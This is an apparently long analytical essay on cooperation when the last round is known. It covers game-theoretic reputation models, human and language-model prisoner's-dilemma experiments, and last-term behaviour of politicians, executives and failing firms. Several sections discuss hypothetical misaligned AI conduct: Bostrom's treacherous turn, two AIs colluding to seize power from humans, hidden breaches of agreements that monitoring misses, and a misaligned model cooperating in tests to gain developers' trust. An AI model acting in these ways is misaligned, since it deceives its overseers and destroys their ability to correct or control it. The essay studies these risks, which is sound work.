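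Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suspicion of irrationality, however small its probability, can support almost any outcome in a long finite game that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. Which outcome it supports depends on the kind of irrationality that players suspect. For example, a small chance that A is the type to insist on the lopsided bargain, in which A seizes everything every second year and B submits, and to defect forever if B resists, could support that bargain.

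The 1982 result therefore predicts cooperation only if players suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat or something like it. That is a reasonable guess about people, who grow up among others who return favours and resent injuries. It is harder to say what two AIs with unfamiliar goals would suspect of each other.

### Price wars that rarely happen

The same idea can resolve Selten's chain-store paradox, in which 20 rivals enter 20 towns in turn because the chain would rather share each market than fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose the rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain is strong, meaning it would prefer a price war to sharing even if there were only one town. A weak chain has Selten's payoffs but can fight to look strong. If it ever shares a market, the remaining rivals learn it is weak, and they all enter.

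With Selten's payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong, the first 17 rivals stay out. A weak chain would certainly fight any of the first 16 if they entered, and would probably fight the seventeenth. The eighteenth rival enters because a weak chain has little reason to fight with so few towns left. A weak chain fights it with a probability of one in three. If the chain fights, the next rival raises its estimate of the chance that the chain is strong from one in ten to one in four, and is then indifferent between entering and staying out. A weak chain can expect 91 points over the 20 towns, compared with 40 when everyone knows it is weak.

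The chain needs far less doubt than one might expect from the bound for the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares the two games, using Selten's payoffs for the chain-store game and A and B's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of the unusual type | Last towns in which a rival might enter | Rounds left when imitation of tit-for-tat is no longer guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 62 |
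| 1 in 20 | 4 | 122 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 602 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 6,002 |

Halving the doubt adds about one town in the chain-store game but nearly doubles the number of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of this difference may arise because the prisoner's dilemma figure is a loose bound, while the chain-store figures are exact.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reach a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by assuming a different doubt. In their model, the chain's rivals suspect that it may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this suspicion shrinks towards nothing, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the threat of them still deters entry, so counting price wars would not reveal the chain's reputation.

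Reputation helps a weak chain only if the chain is also patient. Kreps and Wilson calculate a minimum discount factor, which is 0.4 with Selten's payoffs. Below it, the chain shares the market with the first rival to enter.

Reputation becomes more destructive when both sides have one to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain that faces the same rival repeatedly, where the rival may also be a type that prefers to enter even if it meets a price war. A weak chain and a weak rival may then fight for some time, each hoping the other will give in first. A reputation for never backing down could have the same effect between the two AIs. Each might attack early to look dangerous, even if both would have accepted an equal division.

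### What a clean record proves

In a thousand-round game with q at 0.05, B may cooperate in each of the first 878 rounds. A's estimate of the probability that B is the tit-for-tat type is then still 5 per cent, because both types would have behaved the same way. A rational B will still defect in the last round.

A needs much more confidence that B is the tit-for-tat type to cooperate near the end. With two rounds left, a rational B will defect in both. If A cooperates in the first of them and B is the tit-for-tat type, A gets 3 points and can then get 5 by defecting in the last round. If B is rational, A gets 0 and then 1. A should therefore cooperate in the first round, rather than defect in both, only if it thinks B is at least one-third likely to be the tit-for-tat type. A's estimate can rise from 5 per cent to a third only if B continues to cooperate in rounds when a rational B might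 have defected.

*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, by Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), models an agent who decides in each period whether to stay in business or quit for good. A strong agent always stays. A weak one quits when the current value of staying, called the stakes, falls low enough. Staying when the stakes are high doesn't affect an agent's reputation, because both types do it, but its reputation jumps if it stays when the stakes reach a new low. For example, if a weak agent would have quit with a probability of 90 per cent, staying raises the estimated probability that the agent is strong from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. In this model, an agent's reputation depends on its initial reputation and the worst conditions it has survived.

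The danger can also arise when betrayal offers an unusually large gain. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. This person builds credibility by repeatedly giving accurate, valuable information or doing useful services, and may later benefit from exploiting that reputation. A double agent, for instance, might report truthfully on minor matters so that his employers will believe a lie about an important one. Because his accurate reports are valuable to them, a long arrangement can still benefit both sides without a contract.

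A and B's payoffs determine how high the stakes must be for A to attack. Suppose they play an endless game at d = 0.9 and both follow grim trigger. In an ordinary year, A gains 2 points by attacking but loses future points worth 18 now. If the stakes are ten times higher in a single year, an attack in that year gains 20 points, so A attacks. Nothing about A has changed, and B could not have learned from earlier years what A would do with so much at stake.

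### Reputations that fade

In the 1982 models, everyone sees every move, so a single lapse destroys a reputation. A pretender therefore has a strong reason never to lapse, and Kreps and Wilson accept that reputation seems to be more powerful when it is more fragile. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) instead studies a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived partners under imperfect monitoring.

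Suppose a restaurant can cook carefully or cut corners. Some customers believe it may be the kind that always cooks carefully, and each of them sees only whether the meal was good. If customers were certain that even an ordinary restaurant would take care tonight, they would put a bad meal down to luck, and the restaurant's reputation would not suffer. An ordinary restaurant would then have no reason to take care. So it must sometimes cut corners, and over many meals customers learn what kind of restaurant it is. Once they have firm beliefs, one more bad meal barely changes them, so each small lapse does little harm to its reputation. But the lapses add up, and the reputation eventually disappears.

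Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens almost surely in every equilibrium if the partners could eventually tell careful from careless conduct by counting the signs. A reputation can last only if it is for behaviour the player would choose in equilibrium anyway. The result concerns the very long run, so a patient restaurant can still benefit from its reputation for years. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations could last if customers had fresh reasons for doubt, for example because the restaurant might change hands.

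This is a problem for the two AIs if they can break their agreement in small, hidden ways. B might move a little computing power across the agreed boundary or secretly design weapons, while A sees only an ambiguous rise in B's energy use. B's reputation with A would then not restrain B for long, unless B were repeatedly retrained or replaced, renewing A's uncertainty about it.

### The treacherous turn

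In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change its goals, and turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. Its aims stay the same throughout, but it has less to lose by acting on them as its power grows.

A rational B that imitates tit-for-tat is doing something similar. Its good conduct really does benefit A, but B would have behaved the same way whether or not it meant to defect at the end. In both cases, a longer record of good conduct adds little evidence, because a pretender would have produced it too. Behaviour under a real temptation would be more informative, provided the AI didn't recognise the temptation as a test.

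A and B, however, both know when their game will end, so A can stop cooperating as the end approaches. In Bostrom's story, the AI turns on people when it is strong enough, and it may be able to judge that moment better than they can. They could still be trusting it when it acts.

The losses also differ. When B defects in the 1982 model, A loses a few points and can defect in return for the rest of the game. By then, about 880 rounds of mutual cooperation have earned A some 1,750 points more than mutual defection would have, so A comes out ahead even if it was 95 per cent sure all along that B was pretending. A would end up worse off if it lost more than those 1,750 points to the final defection, and after a successful treacherous turn people could neither retaliate nor recover what they had lost.

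The two AIs could also turn on each other. Until humans lose control, A and B need each other's help, so B has the same reasons to be a reliable partner whether it intends to share the world or seize it. A would learn more if humans secretly offered to spare B if it betrayed A, and B refused. Even then, A couldn't be sure of B, because a B that hoped to take everything later would also turn down a smaller reward now.

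## What people and language models do in the last round

In the last round of a game with a known end, players have no future dealings to protect. Anyone who still cooperates must have another reason, such as feeling bound by a promise or caring about the other player, unless they have not thought about the end. In experiments with a known last round, early play therefore shows whether people give up cooperation as backward induction predicts, and last-round play gives a rough measure of how well inner motives sustain cooperation on their own.

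### People learn when to stop

For decades the experiments seemed to contradict one another. Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that as people gained experience, they settled into mutual defection in earlier rounds. Andreoni and Miller reported in 1993 that the first defection came later with experience. To find out why the results differed, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects in all, and ran a new one.

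In the new experiment, students at New York University played prisoner's dilemmas of either four or eight rounds and always knew the length. They played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a lone defector got 63 points and a lone cooperator 22. In the hard version, these figures were 87 and 5, so defecting was more tempting and cooperating was riskier.

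The table lists the percentage of choices that were cooperative. Backward induction predicts zero in every cell.

| Version | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

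With practice, subjects cooperated more at the start of the eight-round games but less at the end of every version. Last-round cooperation fell from 8 per cent overall to under 4 per cent.

Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people do so because cooperation is a better bet in longer games. Suppose A and B play ten rounds, and A is again unsure whether B will play grim trigger or always defect. If B plays grim trigger, A gets 30 points by doing the same and 14 by always defecting. If B always defects, A gets 9 points with grim trigger and 10 by defecting. A stands to gain 16 points and lose only 1, so grim trigger is the better plan if there is at least a 6 per cent chance that B is playing it. In a two-round game, A would have to be certain that B was playing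 grim trigger.

The experiment's payoffs made it possible to compare the two explanations. In both the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game, a player needed to be about 41 per cent confident that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, although the longer game takes twice as many steps of backward reasoning. So the length of a game seems to matter mainly because it changes what players can gain by cooperating.

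By their last game, most subjects used what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a chosen round as long as the other player does, then defecting for the rest of the game. About 60 per cent of play fitted this pattern in the first game and 85 per cent in the last. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the threshold gradually moves earlier with experience. In the easy eight-round version, among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved about one round earlier every ten games. People seem to approach the conclusion of backward induction one step at a time, by learning what their partners do.

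This also explains why the earlier studies disagreed. Beginners often defect in an early round and then go back to cooperating. As they settle on a threshold, these stray defections disappear, so the average first defection comes later, as Andreoni and Miller found. But the last round in which people cooperate comes earlier, which is the unravelling that Selten and Stoecker saw.

Unravelling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and used the results to simulate a thousand games. In the easy eight-round version, more than 80 per cent of simulated players cooperated in the first round even at the end of the simulation, though the rate was still falling. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. One reason for the difference is that players in the easy eight-round version lost little by cooperating somewhat too much, so they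 had little incentive to change.

Quick reactions can also slow unravelling. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, whose data are among the five sets that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, concluded that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly. A player who defects first then has the advantage only briefly. Two AIs might react to each other much faster than people do, but this would help only while the victim of an attack could still respond.

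### How much temptation a scruple can withstand

Cooperation in the last round depends heavily on how much a player gives up by cooperating, so low rates don't necessarily mean that inner motives hardly matter. In one part of Friedman and Oprea's experiment, the same people played eight-round games with different payoffs. On the scale of A and B's table, a player could gain either 1.3 or 2.7 extra points by defecting against a cooperator, while the loss from cooperating against a defector stayed the same. In the last round of their final game, 23 per cent cooperated when the gain was 1.3 points and 3 per cent when it was 2.7.

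The other earlier experiments fit this pattern. Last-round cooperation was highest, at 27 per cent, in the study where players gained the least from defecting, about 0.9 points. In the remaining treatments it was between 0 and 12 per cent. The comparison is rough, because each figure comes from a single game and the studies gave their subjects different amounts of practice, but it suggests that many people who resist a small temptation give in to a larger one.

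However, last-round figures may understate people's scruples. By then, one player in many pairs has already defected, so someone who would cooperate with a cooperative partner doesn't have one. Others may defect only because they expect their partner to. But Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments that separated these motives from concern about the future, and both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons. No one in the new experiment cooperated regardless of what the other player did, and even the most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times.

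Andrew Mao and colleagues found more hopeful results in a much longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017) reports that the first defection moved to earlier rounds for about a week and then stopped moving. About 40 per cent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who avoided unravelling even when this cost them a lot.

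A minority of this size can stop the others from defecting ever earlier. Suppose that 40 per cent of partners are resilient cooperators, who cooperate until someone betrays them, and the rest defect from round 8. With A and B's payoffs, a selfish player who defects from round 7, one round before the majority, gets 26 points. A selfish player who waits until round 10 gets 32 points against a resilient cooperator and 23 against anyone else, or 26.6 on average. Waiting is slightly better, so defection does not start any earlier. But the selfish player still defects in round 10, at the resilient cooperator's expense.

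### Is it reputation?

The reputation account from 1982 predicts that rational players will imitate tit-for-tat until near the end. Andreoni and Miller tested this by varying how much subjects could gain from a good reputation. Some subjects played 20 ten-round games, keeping the same partner for all ten rounds of a game, while others changed partners after every round. Those who kept the same partner cooperated more. Another group knew there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, which gave them a stronger reason to cooperate, and they generally did.

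In the first ten-round game in which subjects kept the same partner, 36 per cent cooperated in the first round and 14 per cent in the tenth. By the last such game, 86 per cent cooperated in the first round and none in the tenth. Subjects seem to have learned that cooperating benefited them early in a game but not at the end, as the reputation account implies. If practice had only made them more selfish, first-round cooperation would have fallen too.

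A later experiment is harder to reconcile with that account. In *Revealed reputations in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2015), Caleb Cox and colleagues had one player move first in each round and the other respond. They showed first movers how their current partner had behaved in an earlier experiment, so second movers could no longer build a false reputation. Cooperation rose, although under the reputation account it should have fallen. First movers trusted partners with good records more, but did not trust partners with bad records any less.

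Embrey and colleagues also found only limited support for the idea that a few unusually cooperative people sustain cooperation. When they removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, cooperation unravelled somewhat faster, but the effect seemed small. They note that their subjects' beliefs changed a lot from one game to the next, whereas the 1982 model describes a single game with fixed starting beliefs. Reputation probably explains part of why people cooperate early on, but the experiments give little reason to think it makes them cooperate in the final round.

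### A single choice for a large jackpot

Laboratory stakes are small. In the New York experiment, nobody earned more than $35 in a session. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied much larger stakes on the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked and then secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything. If both stole, neither got anything.

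The contestants chose to split about 53 per cent of the time, well above the average cooperation rate of about 37 per cent that a meta-analysis by Friederike Mengel reports for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory. So some people still cooperate when large sums are at stake. But contestants cooperated most when the jackpot was what van den Assem and his co-authors call "big peanuts", a sum that was small by the show's standards even if it would have been a lot of money elsewhere.

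The show differs from A and B's last round in two ways that favour cooperation. First, a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, whereas an AI that keeps its word while the other attacks gets 0 points instead of 1. Second, although the choice was final between the two contestants, friends, employers and strangers could see it on television, so stealing could harm a contestant's reputation. Contestants still chose to steal almost half the time.

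### Language models that know which round is the last

Researchers can run the same tests on language models, which can read the rules of a game, follow its history and choose a move in each round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these games concern cooperation, and one is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as A and B's table. The prompts stated how many rounds there would be and which round the model was in. They labelled the options with neutral letters so that a model could not choose "cooperate" based on its name.

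The analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the models. Claude models come from Anthropic, Gemini models from Google and GPT models from OpenAI.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
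| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Its written reasoning shifted from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect" in the last round. Affonso compares this behavior with the 1982 account of reputation. It also resembles a threshold strategy with the threshold at round 10. Experienced people would have moved the threshold earlier, but the models could not learn from previous games because their prompts contained only the history of the current one.

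Claude Opus 4.6 did not cooperate less in the last round. Affonso contrasts its cooperation rate of 57 per cent with 10 to 20 per cent for people, although the experienced subjects studied by Embrey and colleagues cooperated less than 4 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake.

The 57 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 needs careful reading. It represents 41 of 72 ten-round games, all played against simple programs, including tit-for-tat and one that always defects, with one trial for each combination. Gemini 3 Pro and the other most capable models were tested the same way. A methodological note in the paper gives a sample as small as seven for such models, but its other tables all give 72. The ten games also differ. In one, players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and neither choice is always the selfish one.

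The average also covers partners that the model treated differently. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5 per cent after its partner had defected. If it behaved the same way in round 10, it cooperated with nearly every partner that had just cooperated, and most of its defections were retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, defected against every partner in that round, including the program that always cooperates.

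### Cooperation without looking ahead

A model that cooperates in the last round may value fairness, or it may not have worked out that the other player can no longer retaliate. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out the second explanation. Opus 4.6 referred to fairness and mutual benefit in its reasoning, which is some evidence that it values fairness, but a model could write this without having considered defecting.

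The second possibility does occur in smaller models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable model family. Four copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so for every token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group gained 0.6 overall.

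People who play this game usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then reduce their contributions, by about 0.9 tokens a round in the data Teo used for comparison. Average contributions from models of every size rose slightly instead. The largest model, once trained to follow instructions, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt pointed out that the current round was the last, its contributions didn't change, apart from one result that Teo treats as noise.

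Teo concludes that these models recall a response that suits the type of game rather than working out what to do in a particular round. The paper is a working draft about one family of models, and the largest of them is small compared with the models that defected in Affonso's last round. Teo suggests that the ability to reason backward may appear only in more capable models. If so, a weak model that cooperates in the last round could stop doing so as it improves, even if its motives stay the same.

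GPT-4o Mini's generosity in the gossip experiment may have the same cause. It kept giving when the last round was known, though it was instructed to pursue its own interest.

### What the prompt says about the end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) replaced the known last round with a known chance of ending. In their tournaments, language models played prisoner's dilemmas with A and B's payoffs against one another and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, strategies with high scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them. The prompts included an instruction to maximise total score and the chance that the game would end after each round.

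In most of the tournaments, the chance of another round was 90 or 75 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that grim trigger requires with these payoffs. In one tournament it was 25 per cent. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

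Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end too soon for cooperation to be worthwhile. GPT-4o Mini cooperated even more than before and had disappeared from the tournament by the third phase. By the end, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it went on, so small differences between the figures mean little. But the gap in the last row is too large to dismiss, and it shows that two models can look alike while cooperation is worthwhile and still behave very differently when it isn't.

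An experiment can't show how players respond to a known last round if it hides the end from them. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their own earlier paper, which had described a prisoner's dilemma whose players knew that it could not last longer than 15 rounds. Backward induction predicts constant defection in such a game, so the models' frequent cooperation looked like a clear departure from it. In the records, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompts had told the models the current round number but nothing about when the game would end.

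The models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their valid answers, through to round 15. But nothing the models were given showed that round 15 was the last, so even a selfish player could have had good reason to cooperate in it. Their choices are therefore compatible with the theory they had seemed to contradict.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that when some models ran out of space for their answers and returned nothing, the software silently filled in a fixed move. This affected all four games they studied. A surprising result about a model's last move may therefore come from the prompt or the software, and readers need to see both to judge it.

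### What worthless points can show

A language model can't use the points it earns in these games, but an experiment can still show whether it changes its behaviour because a round is the last. Gemini 3 Pro clearly does, so an AI capable of helping to seize power would very likely be able to recognise the same opportunity. This doesn't show whether the AI would take it. A model may treat a game as a puzzle in which the right answer is the highest score, and defect without wanting to exploit anyone in earnest. A model that cooperates when nothing is at stake may also defect when it could gain everything it wants.

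Results also depend on the wording of the game and the version of the model. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same bluffing game differently, GPT-4o Mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to about 65 per cent, while a Claude model's rate stayed near 59 per cent. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent over several releases, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent. Claude Sonnet's last-round cooperation nearly doubled between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Affonso's data cover models available by the spring of 2026, and given these shifts, later models may behave differently.

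Round 10 also may not really be the last round for a model, because it has an audience, like the contestants on *Golden Balls*. Developers read the results of such experiments and decide which models to release, restrict or retrain. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a reason to cooperate to the end, because it would give up only worthless points and might gain people's trust.

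## Departing officials, retiring executives and failing firms

A governor who cannot run again knows the day she will leave office, and a chief executive usually knows the year he will retire. If concern for the future keeps them honest and careful, they should behave worse as they leave. Researchers test this by comparing those who are leaving with those who are staying, but a difference between the two groups could have other causes. The leavers may have been worse at the job all along, which economists call selection, or the trouble that made them leave may also have changed how they behaved.

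### Governors and mayors in their last term

Term limits allow a fairly clean comparison, because the law determines who can't run again. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) studied US governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending responded to a binding term limit if the governor was a Democrat. Over the period as a whole, both were higher under governors who couldn't run again. The effect faded when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, and they suspected that they had left something out.

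*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) argues that the missing factor was selection. In the early postwar years, most governors facing a term limit could serve only one term, so they were newcomers. Fourteen states later changed to a two-term limit. Last-term governors in those states had already won re-election, so voters had removed some of the incompetent governors, and those who remained had more experience.

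Alt and colleagues used these changes and data from 1950 to 2000 to separate the effects of incentives from those of competence. The table compares two groups of governors with first-term governors who could not run again.

| | First-term governors who could run again | Re-elected governors who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
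| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 points higher | no clear difference |
| What the difference measures | Incentives | Selection and experience |

The two effects were about the same size, so a re-elected governor with no election ahead performed about as well as a newcomer who wanted a second term. Governors who reach a second term are better than average, which would explain why the last-term effect seemed to vanish even though elections still influenced governors. The study assumes that lower taxes and spending mean better performance, which not every voter would accept.

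Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians’ Term Length*, found that states that moved from two-year to four-year terms for governors cut spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. This fits the idea that governors spend less when they expect more time in office, but governors with four-year terms also face voters half as often, so the result is not a direct test of what happens in a last term.

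Studies of the US Congress are less consistent. Alt and colleagues mention two that found that retiring members voted less often but found no significant change in how they voted. They also mention three that found that members voted more in line with their own views in their final term.

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, measured corruption among Brazilian mayors, who can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. In Itapetinga, the auditors found that officials had announced tenders for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had bid in time.

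Using the reports on 476 municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimated that 5.5 per cent of the audited money went to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. After allowing for other differences, they estimate that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not, and that a mayor in a last term stole about $55,000 more.

Selection could distort this comparison in either direction. Voters may have removed the worst thieves after one term, or the politicians who are best at winning elections may also be best at stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and towns where the incumbent had barely won with towns where he had barely lost. The gap remained in both comparisons. It also held among mayors with equal political experience, which suggests that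 mayors were not simply learning to steal over time. The gap was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, which experience alone would not easily explain.

The effect has not been stable, however. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales used a language model to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015 in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (2025). Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find corruption under a first-term mayor, but differences in the number of cases and the share of money were not statistically significant. Reports from 2003 and 2004 largely reproduced the earlier result. The gap was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015.

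Dahis and colleagues think that prosecutions may explain part of this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012. A mayor who may go to prison after leaving office still has something to lose in a last term, so the courts can replace the next election as a deterrent. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but four terms are too few to rule out coincidence. The rise of a new governing party, which may have recruited less honest candidates, may also have contributed.

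### Executives close to retirement

Research spending reduces a company's reported profit for the year, and often the chief executive's bonus, but the resulting products may not earn anything until after the executive has left. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research in their final years. The reduction was smaller if the executive owned more of the company's shares, whose price depends on profits after the executive leaves.

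Several later studies did not find the same pattern. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's last years, although they had expected cuts. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, showed that the evidence for cuts came mostly from comparing executives of different ages. When he followed the same executives over time in a broad sample of large and medium-sized US companies, he found no cuts.

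Another explanation for the cuts before departures is poor performance, which can both force a company to save money and lead to the chief executive's departure. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman concluded in 1993 that this accounted for the cuts, according to the review in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020).

But the lack of a drop in spending doesn't prove that executives stop responding to incentives. Boards know when retirement is coming and can see research spending in the accounts. Qiang Cheng found in 2004 that, as chief executives approached retirement, companies gave larger option grants to those who increased research spending and smaller ones to those who reduced it. Liu and Liu themselves found, across 13,606 company-years, that retiring executives were more likely to cut research if they had more power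 or if the directors had served for a long time. One would expect this pattern if only some boards prevent the problem. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* raises the possibility that the cuts sometimes protect shareholders' wealth.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, instead studied the dates when executives' shares vest and can be sold. Boards had usually set these dates several years earlier, so current business conditions were unlikely to explain both the dates and the investment. Companies invested less if their chief executives had a lot of equity about to vest. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of vesting equity was associated with a decline of 0.11 per cent in investment growth. The evidence that executives respond to the timing of their pay is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cut research because they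 are retiring.

### Owners and managers of failing firms

The owners of a healthy firm have future profits to protect. In *Looting* (1993), George Akerlof and Paul Romer asked what happens when owners can take out more money than those profits are worth.

Suppose a savings bank would be worth $10 million to its owners if they ran it honestly. They could instead lend recklessly, record large fees on the loans as profit, and pay themselves $15 million in dividends before the bank collapsed. Limited liability means they don't have to cover its debts, and the government has insured the deposits. The owners are $5 million better off if they ruin the bank, whether the collapse costs the public $20 million or $200 million.

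Akerlof and Romer applied this argument to Chile's financial crisis and the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, among other cases. Because these are case studies, they don't give a single estimate of how much owners steal when a firm is near its end. The main rival explanation is gambling, in which the owners of a nearly insolvent bank may make risky loans hoping to save it, because they keep the gains if the loans succeed and the insurer bears most of the losses if they fail. Akerlof and Romer reply that some lenders were so careless that they seemed indifferent to whether anyone would repay. Falling property prices also ruined banks whose owners had neither looted nor gambled.

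Managers can face a last period even if they own little of the firm. Jennifer Arlen and William Carney (1992), in *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets*, consider a manager who lies to investors to keep the share price up. Normally this would put a good job at risk. But if the firm is about to fail, the manager will probably lose the job anyway, and the lie might give the firm enough time to recover. The court cases they reviewed typically involved firms in trouble. They argue that fining the firm does little to deter such a manager, who expects to be gone when it pays.

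The cases may exaggerate the pattern, though. Shareholders have most reason to sue after the share price collapses, so frauds at firms that recovered may never reach a court. Fraud by managers may also have caused some of the failures, rather than the prospect of failure leading managers to commit fraud.

### Sellers who disappear

Bad ratings can lead an eBay seller to quit, but a seller who has already decided to quit can also get more bad ratings as a result. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed individual eBay sellers over time. On average, a seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by about 8 per cent after it. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and departing sellers received more negative ratings just before they left than their lifetime average.

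The late rise in complaints fits a seller who has decided to leave and stops taking care, or who takes payment and never sends the goods. It also fits a seller who ran into trouble, disappointed customers and left because sales had fallen. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave, which makes this second explanation a serious possibility. Because the study followed the same sellers over time, permanent differences between good and bad sellers cannot fully explain the rise, but a run of bad luck still could.

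The motive is clearer when the operators of a whole marketplace disappear with their customers' money, which users call an exit scam. Illegal markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, commonly hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. This stops a seller from taking the money and sending nothing, but it also gives the operators a large sum to steal.

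Suppose a market handles $1 million of sales a week, holds each payment in escrow for two weeks and keeps a 3 per cent commission. It earns $30,000 a week and has $2 million in escrow. If the operators think the market has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each week, they can expect about $3 million in commission before it closes, so they stay. If growing police attention lowers that chance to 98 per cent, the expected commission falls to about $1.5 million, and they would make more by taking the escrow and leaving.

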